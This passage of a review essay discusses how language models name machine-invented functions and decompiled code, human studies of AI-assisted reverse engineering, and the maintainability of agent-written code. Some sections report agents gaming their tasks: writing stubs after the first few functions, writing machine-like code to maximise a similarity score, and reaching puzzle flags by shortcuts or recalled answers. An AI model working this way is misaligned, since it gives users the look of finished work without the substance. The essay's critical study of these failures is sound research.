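These models are several generations old, but later ones also relied on names. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in Python classes and asked language models to summarize the code. GPT-4o scored the summaries on a 100-point scale. Its own scores for whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognized Minesweeper from the original code of a class that implements it, but without the names it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

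Removing names mattered much less for solutions to programming contests, where GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names in these programs are typically about two letters long, and the programs often use standard algorithms that a model can recognize by their structure. A function that a synthesizer invents may have neither a helpful name nor a familiar structure, so AutoDoc's model has a harder task than the models in either of these tests.

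Grand and colleagues say that AutoDoc makes functions legible to people as well as to language models. They support this with the number of tasks solved and their own inspection of the libraries, but they didn't test it on human readers.

### Wrong names and how they spread

On inspection, they found several bad descriptions in the drawing domain, where programs move a pen forward and turn it. The model named a function that draws polygons turtle_loop_move_rotate, which lists the steps but doesn't mention the polygon. Another function draws a polygon with sides two units long. The model called it double_length_loop_move_rotate and wrote that the length doubles on each pass through the loop, which would make the pen spiral outward.

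Because the model is given its earlier descriptions, it can repeat a phrase that no longer applies. Grand and colleagues call this "doubling down". Two functions in the same library draw snowflakes, one with small polygons as arms and the other with medium ones. Their descriptions are identical, so a reader has to check the code to tell them apart. Both descriptions also wrongly describe the arms as lines.

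One mistake affected six of the ten function descriptions in the word-editing library. The functions split a word into letters using the pattern `'.'`, which appears to match any letter, as it does in many pattern languages. The model interpreted it as a literal period, so the six descriptions refer to pieces of text "separated by periods", although the test words came from an English dictionary.

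One name in that library could easily cause a bug. A reader would expect replace_first_occurrence("apple", "p", "x") to replace the first p and return "axple". Instead, it removes the word's first letter, whatever it is, and puts the other two strings in front in reverse order, returning "xppple". The consonant function, which calls this one, repeats the phrase "first occurrence" in its description. In the scene library, filter_objects_by_material keeps only metal objects. Its description says it returns objects of "the specified material", but the caller cannot specify one.

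These errors resemble the name replaceChars, which misled developers in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment. A reader knows to look up what fn_44 does but may not bother to look up replace_first_occurrence.

### Testing a name by rebuilding the function

AutoDoc doesn't check the names it receives. Nazari and colleagues built NomNom, a system that tries to reject bad names before anyone sees them. They tested it on DreamCoder's list-processing programs, including the sorting program traced in the previous section.

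When Nazari and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 only the code for two machine-invented functions, it named both incorrectly. It gave the name `getFirstItemMinThanArgumentValue` to g2, which returns the largest item in a list, and `findNearestNumber` to g1, which finds the nth smallest. The same model named the functions accurately when they were rewritten in ordinary Python with the built-ins `max` and `sorted`, so the model seems to have depended on recognizing familiar code.

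NomNom gives the model evidence of what the function does, then tests the name:

1. It runs the program on the user's examples and records the function's inputs and outputs.
2. It shows these records and the code to a language model and asks for a name.
3. It gives a second model only the name and the types of the inputs and output, and asks it to write the function.
4. It puts the rebuilt function into the program and runs the examples again. If the results are still correct, it keeps the name. Otherwise it starts again from step 2, up to 20 times.

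Step 1 needs a special interpreter for functions like g1, which return another function. NomNom waits until the program has called the returned function and then records the whole chain, such as g1([9, 2, 7, 1])(3) = 7. It also names the lowest-level functions first, so that their names can help it name the functions that call them.

When the program sorts [9, 2, 7, 1], g2 receives the lists [1], [2, 1], [2, 7, 1] and [9, 2, 7, 1] and returns 1, 2, 7 and 9. The first model proposed the name findLargestElement. From that name, the second model wrote this function, shown here with different variable names:

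```python
def findLargestElement(items):
    largest = 0
    for item in items:
        if item > largest:
            largest = item
    return largest
```

The sorting program still worked with this version, so NomNom kept the name. For g1, the first model proposed genNextGreaterValue. The second model wrote a function from that name, but the function failed, so NomNom rejected the name.

Nazari and colleagues tested the method on 144 programs containing 344 functions. They wrote a reference name for each function and counted a proposed name as correct if its spelling was similar enough to the reference. The first three columns of the table are percentages of all functions, and the last is the accuracy of the names each version offered.

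| Version | Correct name | Wrong name | No name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 20 | 62 | 18 | 24 |
| With recorded inputs and outputs | 58 | 39 | 3 | 60 |
| With the rebuild check | 34 | 8 | 58 | 82 |
| With retries, lowest functions first | 59 | 17 | 24 | 79 |

(The last row assumes that the full system offered a name for 76% of functions. Nazari and colleagues also give a figure of 72%.)

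Most of the improvement in accuracy, from 24% to 60%, came from showing the model each function's recorded inputs and outputs. The full system correctly named nearly the same number of functions as the version with only those recordings, but it gave less than half as many wrong names and left about a quarter of the functions unnamed. This is better for readers, because a missing name slows them down but a wrong one can lead them to make a mistake.

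### What the rebuild check misses

The rebuilt function isn't equivalent to g2. For the list [−3, −5] it returns 0 instead of −3, because it starts from 0 and no item is larger. For an empty list it also returns 0, while g2 stops with an error. The check didn't detect either difference because none of the recorded lists was empty or contained a negative number.

In this case the name is right and only the rebuilt code is faulty, but a wrong name could pass in the same way if the user's examples don't expose it. The smallest item in each of the four recorded lists is 1, so multiplying the largest item by the smallest also gives 1, 2, 7 and 9. If the first model had proposed multiplyLargestBySmallest, the rebuilt function would have passed, even though it would return 40 for the list [5, 8] and g2 returns 8. A second sorting example, such as [6, 4], would expose the error, because g2 would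 receive the list [4] and the rebuilt function would return 16 instead of 4.

The check also rejects many good names. In one run it rejected 82 of the 198 names that matched the reference (41%) and accepted 25 of the 146 that did not (17%). A correct name can fail if it doesn't specify a detail. For example, a model asked to write getNthSmallest might count from zero, as programmers often do, and return the second smallest item when n is 1.

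A name can also pass the check without being helpful. A model could probably rebuild g2 from the name takeFirstItemWithNoLargerItem, which describes the code accurately, but the reader would still have to work out that this item is the largest.

The accuracy figures have a different weakness, because they depend on spelling. Nazari and colleagues used Jaro similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many letters two words share in roughly the same places. They counted anything above 0.7 as a match. The names getNthSmallest and getNthLargest score about 0.83, so they would count as a match. Ellis and colleagues confused the two when they described g1. The rebuild check would catch this error, since a function that returns the nth largest item would give 9 instead of 1 for n = 1. The spelling measure can also be too strict, as when it rejected countElementsMatchingValue because the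 reference name was countOccurrencesOfK.

### Whether the names helped people

Nazari and colleagues also ran two studies with 18 students each. In one, the students explained what the functions in four programs did and how they worked together. Each student saw two programs with names that GPT-3.5 had chosen from the code alone and two with names from NomNom. Scores averaged 18% with the names chosen from the code alone and 76% with NomNom's.

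The study shows that good names are much better than bad ones, but not how much they help compared with no names, because it had no condition with neutral names such as g1 and g2. The simpler method had given four of the 12 functions nonsensical names and the other eight misleading ones. Some students noticed that a name didn't fit but trusted it anyway. They might have scored higher than 18% with no names at all.

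The 76% score may also be higher than NomNom would usually achieve, because the researchers judged all of its names in these four programs appropriate, while about a fifth of its names across the larger set were wrong. A student asked what findLargestElement does can also answer from the name without understanding the code. The questions about how the functions worked together were a better test, and students did better on those too, though some admitted to guessing from the names. Even with good names, students complained that the programs did simple things in complicated ways.

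In the other study, students rated the names from 0 (inappropriate) to 1 (appropriate). The average was 0.11 for the simpler method and 0.89 for NomNom. The students could see the recorded inputs and outputs, and most just checked whether the name fitted them. NomNom relies on the same records, so the students would probably have missed many of the same errors. If they had seen only the four lists above, they would have had no reason to reject multiplyLargestBySmallest, and the rebuild check would not have rejected it either.

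### Functions without a human name

NomNom's results provide little evidence about functions that correspond to no familiar idea. Nazari and colleagues needed a reference name for every function, so they left out the eight programs they could not explain.

LILO's model had the option of answering "null" but never used it, even for functions with no obvious purpose. It named one of them pen_forward_rotate_move_pen_forward_rotate. This function moves the pen twice and turns it after each move, and different programs use it to draw a vertical line, a short line and the arms of a snowflake. The name lists the steps, so it gives readers little help in deciding when to use the function. The function u(a, b) = 3 + a × b from the previous section has the same problem.

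The simplest solution is often to remove such a function and put its code back wherever a program calls it. Removing u adds only one symbol, and the reader has one fewer definition to learn. Removing a function that appears in hundreds of programs would add much more code.

It may be worth inventing a word for a function that recurs that often. Programmers had to learn what "map" means before it could save them any reading. A new word is worth learning if someone can define it without retracing the code. For example, g2 can be defined as "the largest item". The maze library's f4, which looks up a cell and passes the result on, is hard to define this way. Neither LILO nor NomNom distinguishes a useful new idea from an accidental fragment of code. NomNom's failure to name a function is only weak evidence that the function is a fragment, because NomNom rejects so many good names.

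### Starting from the description

*ShapeLib* (Jones, Guerrero and colleagues, 2025) avoids nameless functions by having a user first describe the functions they want, such as a ladder-style chair back, and supply 20 example shapes with labeled parts. Jones and colleagues object that LILO names functions only after a compression system has chosen them, so a named function may still not correspond to anything meaningful.

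A language model turns each description into a function name, named inputs and a short explanation. It then proposes how the functions could reproduce the example shapes and writes four versions of each function. A geometric check keeps the version that best matches the examples and drops the function if no version works on at least two shapes.

Jones and colleagues compared ShapeLib with ShapeCoder, which chooses functions by compression. ShapeLib's libraries averaged 5.6 functions, while ShapeCoder's averaged 19.2. ShapeLib's functions also corresponded more consistently to particular parts of an object. When the researchers used each system's functions to predict part labels in new shapes, 50% of the predictions were correct with ShapeLib and 25% with ShapeCoder.

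The names and descriptions were still not always accurate. Jones and colleagues checked all 28 functions from their main experiments by hand and found that six departed from the user's description in some detail. In the chair back, for example, each bar should have a square cross-section set by the input bar_thickness, but in some versions the code makes every bar as deep as the whole backrest. Doubling bar_thickness would then make the bars wider but no deeper. The function passed because the check allows small geometric errors, and some of the example chairs didn't have square bars either.

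Thirteen people compared shapes that a language model had edited using the two kinds of library. They judged ShapeLib's results more plausible 75% of the time and closer to the request 73% of the time. This shows that a model could work with the functions, but the participants saw only the shapes, so it doesn't show whether people could read the code. ShapeLib also can only build functions that a user has already thought of, which gives up one of the attractions of library learning.

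Coding agents can reorganize existing programs around a shared library, and they usually give its functions meaningful names. Kovačič and colleagues tested this in 2025 on groups of small and large software projects. In all 12 groups for which they list results, the refactored code was longer than the original by their description-length measure, at 1.2 to 9.1 times its length. Some refactored projects also failed their tests. Claude Code sometimes wrote and imported a library but then rewrote the same functions instead of calling them, so even well-named library functions didn't reduce how much a person had to read.

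Kovačič and colleagues' own system, Librarian, did better on contest solutions. After refactoring, the programs passed 90.7% of their tests, compared with 74.2% for OpenAI's Codex agent and 82.5% for Claude Code. Today's agents are much stronger than the ones in this comparison. Four of the paper's authors also chose between pairs of refactorings. Their instructions were to ignore comments and minor differences in naming, so the results are weak evidence about documentation.

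Lisha and Tsarfaty (2026), in *From Abstraction to Action*, gave language models more freedom. In their task, a program colors tiles on a board of hexagons by following written instructions, such as drawing a blue flower. Each model read example instructions with the finished boards, decided which functions would be useful, and wrote and documented them. Lisha and Tsarfaty then tested how well the same model could follow new instructions using its library.

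A library of 41 human-designed functions gave all four models their highest F1 scores. F1 combines the share of colored tiles that were correct with the share of correct tiles that the program colored. On a 100-point scale, the human library beat the best type of machine-designed library by 3 to 10 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, no machine-designed type scored higher than a minimal library with only basic drawing commands.

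Quality also varied widely between attempts. Two libraries that GPT-5.1 designed under identical conditions scored 81.6 and 70.0. In the weaker one, the model treated the board as a rectangular grid. Seven of its ten functions relied on this assumption, and all seven colored the wrong tiles without producing an error message. One was clearly meant to find a tile's neighbors, but it returned wrong answers.

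The system had already removed functions that failed their own examples, but the same model had written both the functions and the examples. The system never ran the functions on the finished boards, where Lisha and Tsarfaty say the mistake would have shown up on the first run. NomNom and ShapeLib at least compare their functions with examples from another source.

Lisha and Tsarfaty based their documentation step on AutoDoc but intended the documentation for language models rather than people. They measured how well the models used the libraries but did not test whether a person could read the libraries.

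## Reverse engineering of binaries as evidence about unnamed code

The experiments on machine-invented functions did not show how much good names help people compared with no names. Security analysts work with unnamed code every day, because malware and much commercial software come without source code. Researchers have tested whether machine-made names help these analysts.

### What compilation removes

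A processor has no use for variable names, comments or types, so a compiler normally discards them. It also replaces loops and branches with jumps. If the developer then deletes the remaining function names as well, the result is a stripped binary. A decompiler turns the machine code back into something like source code. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, give the example of a short C function that prepares an encoder for use. Slightly abridged, it reads:

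```c
void encoder_init(Encoder *enc, byte *buffer, size_t size, int flags) {
    enc->ptr = buffer;
    enc->end = buffer + size;
    enc->added = 0;
    enc->flags = flags;
}
```

After compilation and decompilation, with the function's own name stripped too, it looks roughly like this:

```c
int64 sub_D5F2(int64 a1, int64 a2, int64 a3, int a4) {
    *(int64 *)(a1)      = a2;
    *(int64 *)(a1 + 8)  = a3 + a2;
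    *(int64 *)(a1 + 16) = 0;
    *(int *)(a1 + 24)   = a4;
    return a1;
}
```

The decompiled code replaces the encoder, a record with four named fields, with a memory address, a1, and identifies the fields only by their distance from it in bytes. A reader can recover some of the meaning, since the function stores a2 and, right beside it, a2 + a3, which suggests that a2 is the start of a block of memory and a3 is its length. But nothing in the code indicates what the zero will count or what a4 controls. The decompiler has also added a return value that the original function didn't have.

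Dramko and colleagues compared 235 decompiled functions with their originals, using four decompilers. Excluding problems with names and types, they found more than a thousand defects, over four per function, and sorted them into 52 kinds. Perfect names would therefore not turn decompiled code back into ordinary source code. They found very few defects to classify in decompiled Java. Compiled Java programs normally keep their class and method names and much of their type information, so how much a reader loses depends on what the compiler discards.

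Analysts rebuild the missing information by hand. In interviews that Dramko and colleagues cite, 16 professionals described getting an overview of the binary, scanning its parts, and then experimenting on the parts that mattered. They look for clues that survive compilation, such as the text of messages, calls to standard libraries and unusual constants, and rename variables as they work out each one's purpose. Another study found that novices tend to start at the beginning of the program and follow it forward, while experts jump around and dismiss irrelevant parts sooner.

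### Learning to guess the lost names

Several tools try to guess the original names. Training data is easy to make because compilers have an option to keep the names. Researchers compile open-source programs with and without names, then decompile both versions to match each placeholder with its original name. A model trained on these pairs can learn which names programmers use in which contexts.

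DIRE (2019) predicts variable names from the text and syntax of decompiled code. DIRTY (2022) also uses the layout of data in memory, and predicts types as well as names. In DIRTY's published evaluation, DIRE recovered the exact original name for 57.5% of variables and DIRTY for 66.4%, but many of the test functions were also in the training data. Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) point out in *Len or index or count, anything but v1* that on functions absent from training, DIRE's score falls to 31.8% and DIRTY's to 36.9%. Those are the functions that matter, since analysts already have tools that recognize copies of known library code.

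Pal and colleagues built VarBERT to recover variable names more accurately in functions it was not trained on. They first trained it to fill in hidden variable names in 5.2 million functions of ordinary C source code, then trained it further on decompiled code. When they trained all three tools on the same data, with no function in both the training and the test set, VarBERT recovered 50.7% of names, DIRTY 38.0% and DIRE 35.9%. DIRTY's score included placeholders such as v2 that it had returned unchanged. Without those, its score was 18.6%.

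A function can be new to a model that was trained on other functions from the same program. With its full training data and a common level of compiler optimization, VarBERT recovered 54.4% of names when the researchers split the data by function, but 42.4% when they held out whole binaries. These scores count only exact matches, which is a harsh test because "counter" is a good substitute for "count". Even so, the drop matters for synthesized code, which may resemble nothing in the training data. VarBERT also picks each name from a fixed list of names programmers have used before, so it can't coin one for a new idea.

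Pal and colleagues tested VarBERT's names on 27 students trained in reverse engineering. Each student saw 13 decompiled functions, some with the names and some without, and chose the best of four descriptions for each function. They were right 66.7% of the time with the names and 55.5% without, and took 110 seconds per function instead of 124. The difference in accuracy is about twice its standard error. But the researchers used only functions for which VarBERT got at least 75% of the names right, and an analyst with no source code can't tell which functions those are.

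### Forty people and four functions

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested names without selecting them for accuracy. The 40 participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one person between jobs, all with experience in reverse engineering. Everyone saw the same four functions, each at most 50 lines long, and answered two questions about each, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line. For each function, each participant was randomly shown either the plain output of the Hex-Rays decompiler or the same output with DIRTY's names and types.

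The names made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. After allowing for experience and the difficulty of each question, the odds of a correct answer were about 7% lower with DIRTY's names. The uncertainty range runs from about 40% lower to 45% higher, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Answers took 26 seconds longer on average, with an uncertainty range from 7 seconds faster to 59 seconds slower, so a large gain in speed looks unlikely.

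The average conceals differences between the four functions.

| What the function does | What happened with DIRTY's names |
|---|---|
| Joins two file paths with a single separator | More correct answers, in about the same time |
| Copies a block of data, negating it if asked | More correct answers, and faster ones |
| Finds an item in an array by its key | Correct answers to one question took over 3.5 minutes longer |
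| Visits every node of a tree | Nearly half the answers to one question were wrong |

Each version of a question had fewer than 20 answers on average, so most of these differences could be chance. For the array function, though, Yang and colleagues identify likely causes. DIRTY named a variable "ret" even though the function never returned it, so readers had to check every return statement. It also named a field "size" when the field held the array's address. An experienced analyst would recognize the plain version of the line using that field as an array lookup, but the wrong name hid the pattern.

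### Two labels the wrong way round

The clearest result comes from the tree function. Participants learned that its three arguments were a tree, a function to call on each node, and some extra information to pass along, and had to say which argument was which. The important lines, somewhat simplified, were these:

```c
// Hex-Rays alone
postorder(int64 *a1, int64 (*a2)(int64, int64 *), int64 a3)
    v5 = a2(a3, a1);

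// with DIRTY's names and types
postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp)
    ret = e(cmp, t);
```

In C, a2(a3, a1) calls the function a2 with two inputs, so the second argument must be the function, and the third is the extra information. DIRTY correctly predicted that the arguments included a tree and a function, but it put the function's label, cmp, on the third argument, even though the line below still calls e.

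Almost everyone who saw the plain version answered correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's labels did not. If the labels had no effect, a gap that large would occur about once in a hundred times. This was only one of eight questions, but the participants' explanations support the result. Those who answered correctly had looked at how the code used the arguments. One wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use." Those who answered incorrectly had relied on the labels, and one explained that "the main giveaway is the naming".

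DIRTY also removed correct information. The decompiler had inferred from the machine code that the second argument was a function, but DIRTY changed its declared type to `void *`, a pointer to anything. A tool could avoid such errors by rejecting any label that contradicts what the decompiler has established. It could also compare a name with the behavior of the code, as NomNom does by rebuilding the function.

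Participants nevertheless much preferred DIRTY's names to the decompiler's, but had no such preference for its types. How helpful they found the names was not significantly related to whether they answered correctly, and people who answered incorrectly tended to think more highly of DIRTY's types. On the function that negates data, people did better with DIRTY's version but complained about the types. A team that chose a naming tool by asking users which one they preferred would learn little about whether the tool helps them understand code.

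Yang and colleagues also report that participants answered more slowly when names were closer to the originals by most of the usual similarity measures. This is weak evidence that good names do harm, because the study used only four functions, each with its own similarity score. The comparison therefore mostly reflects which functions were hard. Three quite different measures gave the same correlation with time, 0.2568, probably because they ranked the four functions in the same order.

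The two studies are compatible. Names helped when most were right, but gave no overall benefit when some were right and others badly wrong.

### Working with a language model

A language model can also summarize a function, answer questions and suggest where a program might be vulnerable. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied how 24 novices and 24 experts used such help over 109 hours of reverse engineering. Each participant worked on two programs, with a language model built into the decompiler for only one of them. One program imitated a server that takes commands over a network, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Each had 26 functions and 420 to 470 lines of code. Participants could read the code but not run it, and had to explain in writing how to get at a secret file.

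Two researchers scored the explanations out of eight. Novices earned about 0.07 points per minute with the model and 0.04 without it, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. This brought them level with the experts, who showed no significant gain from using the model.

The marking scheme probably favored the model. Five of the 14 specific points across the two programs were for recognizing a published algorithm, such as the Base64 encoding or the AES cipher, and language models are good at that. For functions that implemented known algorithms, the model gave the correct name 85% of the time and people 66%. For the other functions, the model was right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts with the model got through several known algorithms more than twice as fast, but they took at least three times as long on two functions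 with custom logic.

Participants who wrote more names, comments and types themselves tended to understand the program better. The number the model wrote had no such relation, although the model's additions raised the total from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes people commit to an idea of what a function does. It could also be that people write more names once they understand more. In the most promising pattern, the model summarized a function and the person then named it. People who did this more often understood programs faster.

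The model also misled three participants, who reported a memory error that didn't exist after the model had suggested it. Each spent more than twice the usual time on that function. The most successful users asked the model few questions about each function, usually when they first opened it, and relied on the model less for long functions. The participants used models from the time of GPT-4o, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

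Experts in the study worked through roughly 400 lines an hour, spending an average of 65 minutes on the smaller program and 69 on the larger. They scored only 60% of the marks across the two, although the programs were small enough for one person to visit every function.

### Letting agents do the reading

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on reverse engineering without a human analyst. The models had the usual reverse-engineering tools and 88 puzzles, each a binary with a hidden password-like "flag" to recover. They solved between 45% and 62% of the puzzles. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 93% of an easier set and 48% of a harder one.

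To find out where the agents failed, the researchers divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to submitting the flag. On the hard puzzles, agents usually recovered the binary's structure but then got stuck on what its logic meant or what conditions a correct input had to meet. Of the failures that a larger budget was meant to fix, it fixed only 14% for Opus 4.7 and 10% for GPT-5, though each figure rests on fewer than 30 puzzles. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that these agents lacked ability rather than time. Stronger models have come out since and can probably solve more of the puzzles.

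Solving a puzzle doesn't prove that a model understood the program. The models could reproduce some of the easier set's flags from the puzzle descriptions alone, presumably because solutions are on the web. An agent can also take a shortcut to a flag without working out the program's logic. Anyone relying on an agent's account of a synthesized program would therefore need to check more than the agent's final answer.

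Another approach is to have a model rewrite the whole binary as readable source code. Kohli, Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on 500 C functions in *SoK*, an October 2026 review. They compiled each function for nine kinds of processor at five levels of optimization, with and without names, which made 45,000 samples. They checked whether the recovered code gave the right outputs, and used a formula based on 31 features of the text to check whether it was more readable than plain decompiler output.

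| Method | Correct outputs | Gain in readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 58% | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 35% | 0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | 33% | 0.33 |

Agent4Decompile, the most accurate method, gained almost nothing in readability. It repeatedly compiles and tests its code and repairs what fails, and the repairs tend to add clutter. Kohli and colleagues saw the same tradeoff in a separate experiment, where one round of compiler feedback raised the share of correct functions by about a quarter but lowered the readability gain by 18%. More heavily optimized binaries were harder to recover correctly.

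The figures may understate what is possible now, since the methods that can use any language model were all run on an open model of moderate size. The readability score also comes from a formula, and such formulas have predicted human understanding poorly. Even so, the basic danger is that a model can produce a clear, well-named function that behaves differently from the binary, and a reader who finds it convincing will misunderstand what the binary does.

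### Agents that optimize the wrong measure

A project at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows how an agent can make code less legible while its readability score improves. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, Archibald and Thijssen (2026) first asked an agent to clean up decompiled programs without any score. The agent worked carefully on the first few functions, then began writing stubs, so in binaries with hundreds of functions only 10–15% received real analysis.

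They then rewarded the agent for code that, once recompiled, had nearly the same control flow as the original binary. Similarity rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95, but the code became harder to read, because the safest way to match the binary was to write C that looked like machine code. In one function that sums an array, the variables result and i both became rax, the name of a processor register.

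Archibald and Thijssen's solution was to add readability to the score:

score = gate × (0.34 × familiarity + 0.33 × simplicity + 0.33 × idiom)

Familiarity measures how predictable the code is to a small language model. Simplicity decreases as branching, nesting and length increase, and idiom decreases as a code checker gives more warnings about things such as placeholder names. The gate is 1 if the control flow is at least 85% similar to the original and 0.1 otherwise.

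On 210 simple test binaries, the average score rose by 0.42, or by 0.51 when the agent could run a compiler. Much of this increase could have come from the gate. Decompiled code usually doesn't compile at first, so code with a value of 0.5 in the parentheses starts with a score of 0.05. Once it compiles and matches the binary, it scores 0.5, even if it is no easier to read. Familiarity and simplicity changed little. Idiom improved more, but a code checker can't verify that names are accurate. If DIRTY had swapped the names "callback" and "context" in the tree function's arguments, they would still have passed.

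Archibald and Thijssen acknowledge that they used the same score to guide the agent and to judge the result, and that nobody has yet tested whether people find the code clearer.

### How far the comparison holds

In both a stripped binary and a library of numbered functions, the code works but its parts have no names. The synthesized library is harder to understand because much of reverse engineering consists of recognizing the choices of the person who designed the program, and no person designed the library. An analyst reading a binary finds a standard cipher, a familiar way of looping through an array, or a message to the user, and infers the rest from it. The naming tools depend on the same regularities because they were trained on human code.

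Even the "custom" functions in Basque and colleagues' programs had an intended purpose, such as handling a request, but functions like the maze library's f4 exist only because a piece of code recurred. Results on binaries therefore probably overstate how well the same tools would name machine-invented functions.

The difference also affects how researchers can measure success. Dramko and colleagues judge a decompiler by how closely its output matches the original source, though they note that the original may not be readable itself. DIRTY and VarBERT are scored on whether their names match the original ones. A synthesized function has no original name, so researchers can only ask whether a proposed name describes the code accurately and whether it helps somebody use or change the function.

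In other ways the synthesized program is easier to understand than a binary. It is often in a high-level language, with its loops and types intact, and unlike malware, it isn't written to hide what it does. Whoever ran the synthesizer can also keep the specification, the examples and a record of the search, all of which an analyst with only a binary has to guess at.

The examples can help a reader tell whether a program's odd behavior is intentional, which the code alone can't show. The maze-walking program described earlier sends its agent into a wall in certain positions, which makes no sense as a design. If none of those positions occurs in the recorded moves that the program had to imitate, nothing in the examples ruled out the mistake, and a maintainer can correct it without worrying about breaking something intentional. An analyst with only a binary would have to consider that the odd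 rule might have a purpose.

A record of the search can also show which tasks led the system to add a function to its library, or whether an instruction raised the score when it first appeared. Researchers can also rerun a search under different conditions, which they can't do with the work of a programmer who has left the company. Real and colleagues used this method to find out why certain pieces of code kept evolving.

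A specification usually describes the whole program, so it helps little in understanding a single function deep inside it. The search history shows that a change improved the score but not why, and when a system tries millions of candidates, the history is far longer than the program. These records are also easy to lose. If a company saves only the finished code, its maintainers will have to reverse engineer a program that may never have had a design to recover.

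## Maintainability of model-written code in real codebases

Code from a language model rarely needs reverse engineering, because it usually has ordinary structure and sensible names. Most of its functions are easy to read individually. Problems are more likely to arise once thousands of functions have accumulated and someone has to change one without breaking the others.

The ISO 25010 standard defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a system to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new circumstances. This covers one of the three tests of understanding, whether people can change a program correctly, and also how much effort the change takes.

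The direct way to measure maintainability is to have someone change the code and record how long it takes and whether the change works. That takes a lot of work, so most researchers use proxies computed from the code, such as duplication, cyclomatic complexity and "code smells", which are patterns like overlong methods that tend to make later work harder. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies. Twelve assessed maintainability, typically by inferring it from such properties instead of measuring later effort. Since scores of this kind predict human understanding poorly, they are weak evidence about the maintainability of AI-generated code.

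A much larger study now in preparation has the same limitation. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to rewind open-source projects to just before a developer resolved an issue, have agents resolve it instead, and compare the two versions. They also plan to track whether technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later, builds up faster from release to release when agents write the code. They expect it to, but have so far published only their plan and hypotheses. All 110 of their measures come from tools that examine code without running it, so the results will show how the code changes but not how hard it becomes to work with.

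### Developers extending code written with an assistant

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured maintenance work directly in a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application of about 2,500 lines. They produced 39 working solutions with AI assistants, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. About 95% of the 151 participants were professionals. The researchers registered their design in advance, which kept them from choosing a favorable comparison afterward.

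| Second-phase result | Starting from code written with AI | Starting from code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min |
| Average CodeHealth (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The apparently large gap in median times has an uncertainty range from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The effect size, a Cliff's delta of −0.079, means that a randomly chosen developer who started from AI-assisted code would be faster than a randomly chosen developer from the other group about 54% of the time. The differences in CodeHealth and self-rated productivity are also small, at 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations, and point in opposite directions.

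The experiment makes a large harm unlikely but could easily have missed a moderate one. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the completion times are their own estimates. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and the comparison leaves out anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing.

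CodeHealth is a commercial score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, that deducts points for code smells. The score can be high even when the code has become much longer. One participant let the assistant add 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large library. This left the next developer with an application about five times as long, yet the solution had the second-highest CodeHealth of the first phase, because the score is an average and a large amount of tidy code raises it.

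The experiment ended in January 2025, when most assistants completed lines of code or answered questions while a developer watched. It therefore provides little evidence about agents that carry out whole tasks. The best evidence on those agents comes from experiments in which agents also do the later work on the code.

### Agents building on agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, developed a method called CodeThread for comparing how maintainable agent-written and human-written code are. They used benchmark tasks in which an agent has to fix a bug or add a feature in a real project. Before giving an agent the task, they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and had the agent rewrite them. They kept a rewrite only if it passed all the tests that the original code passed and had not already solved the benchmark task. An agent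 using the same model then attempted the task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the rewrite.

The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate on agent code for the tasks that all four models could attempt. The bottom row and the task counts for the first three benchmarks follow from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
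|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Solve rates were lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but some of these drops reflect only one or two tasks. GLM 4.7's 13.1-point drop is a difference of 34 tasks, while GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is a difference of two, and every figure in the Multilingual row is a difference of one. Overall, the models' solve rate was 5.5 percentage points lower on agent code. GPT-5 solved the same number of tasks either way, 187 of 406, so the disadvantage isn't universal.

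To find the cause, Patel and colleagues examined 454 cases in which an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. The agent succeeded on the human version in 64% of them, far more than chance would normally produce. But comparing the rewritten code with the original on standard metrics (cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and length) didn't help predict which version the agent would succeed on.

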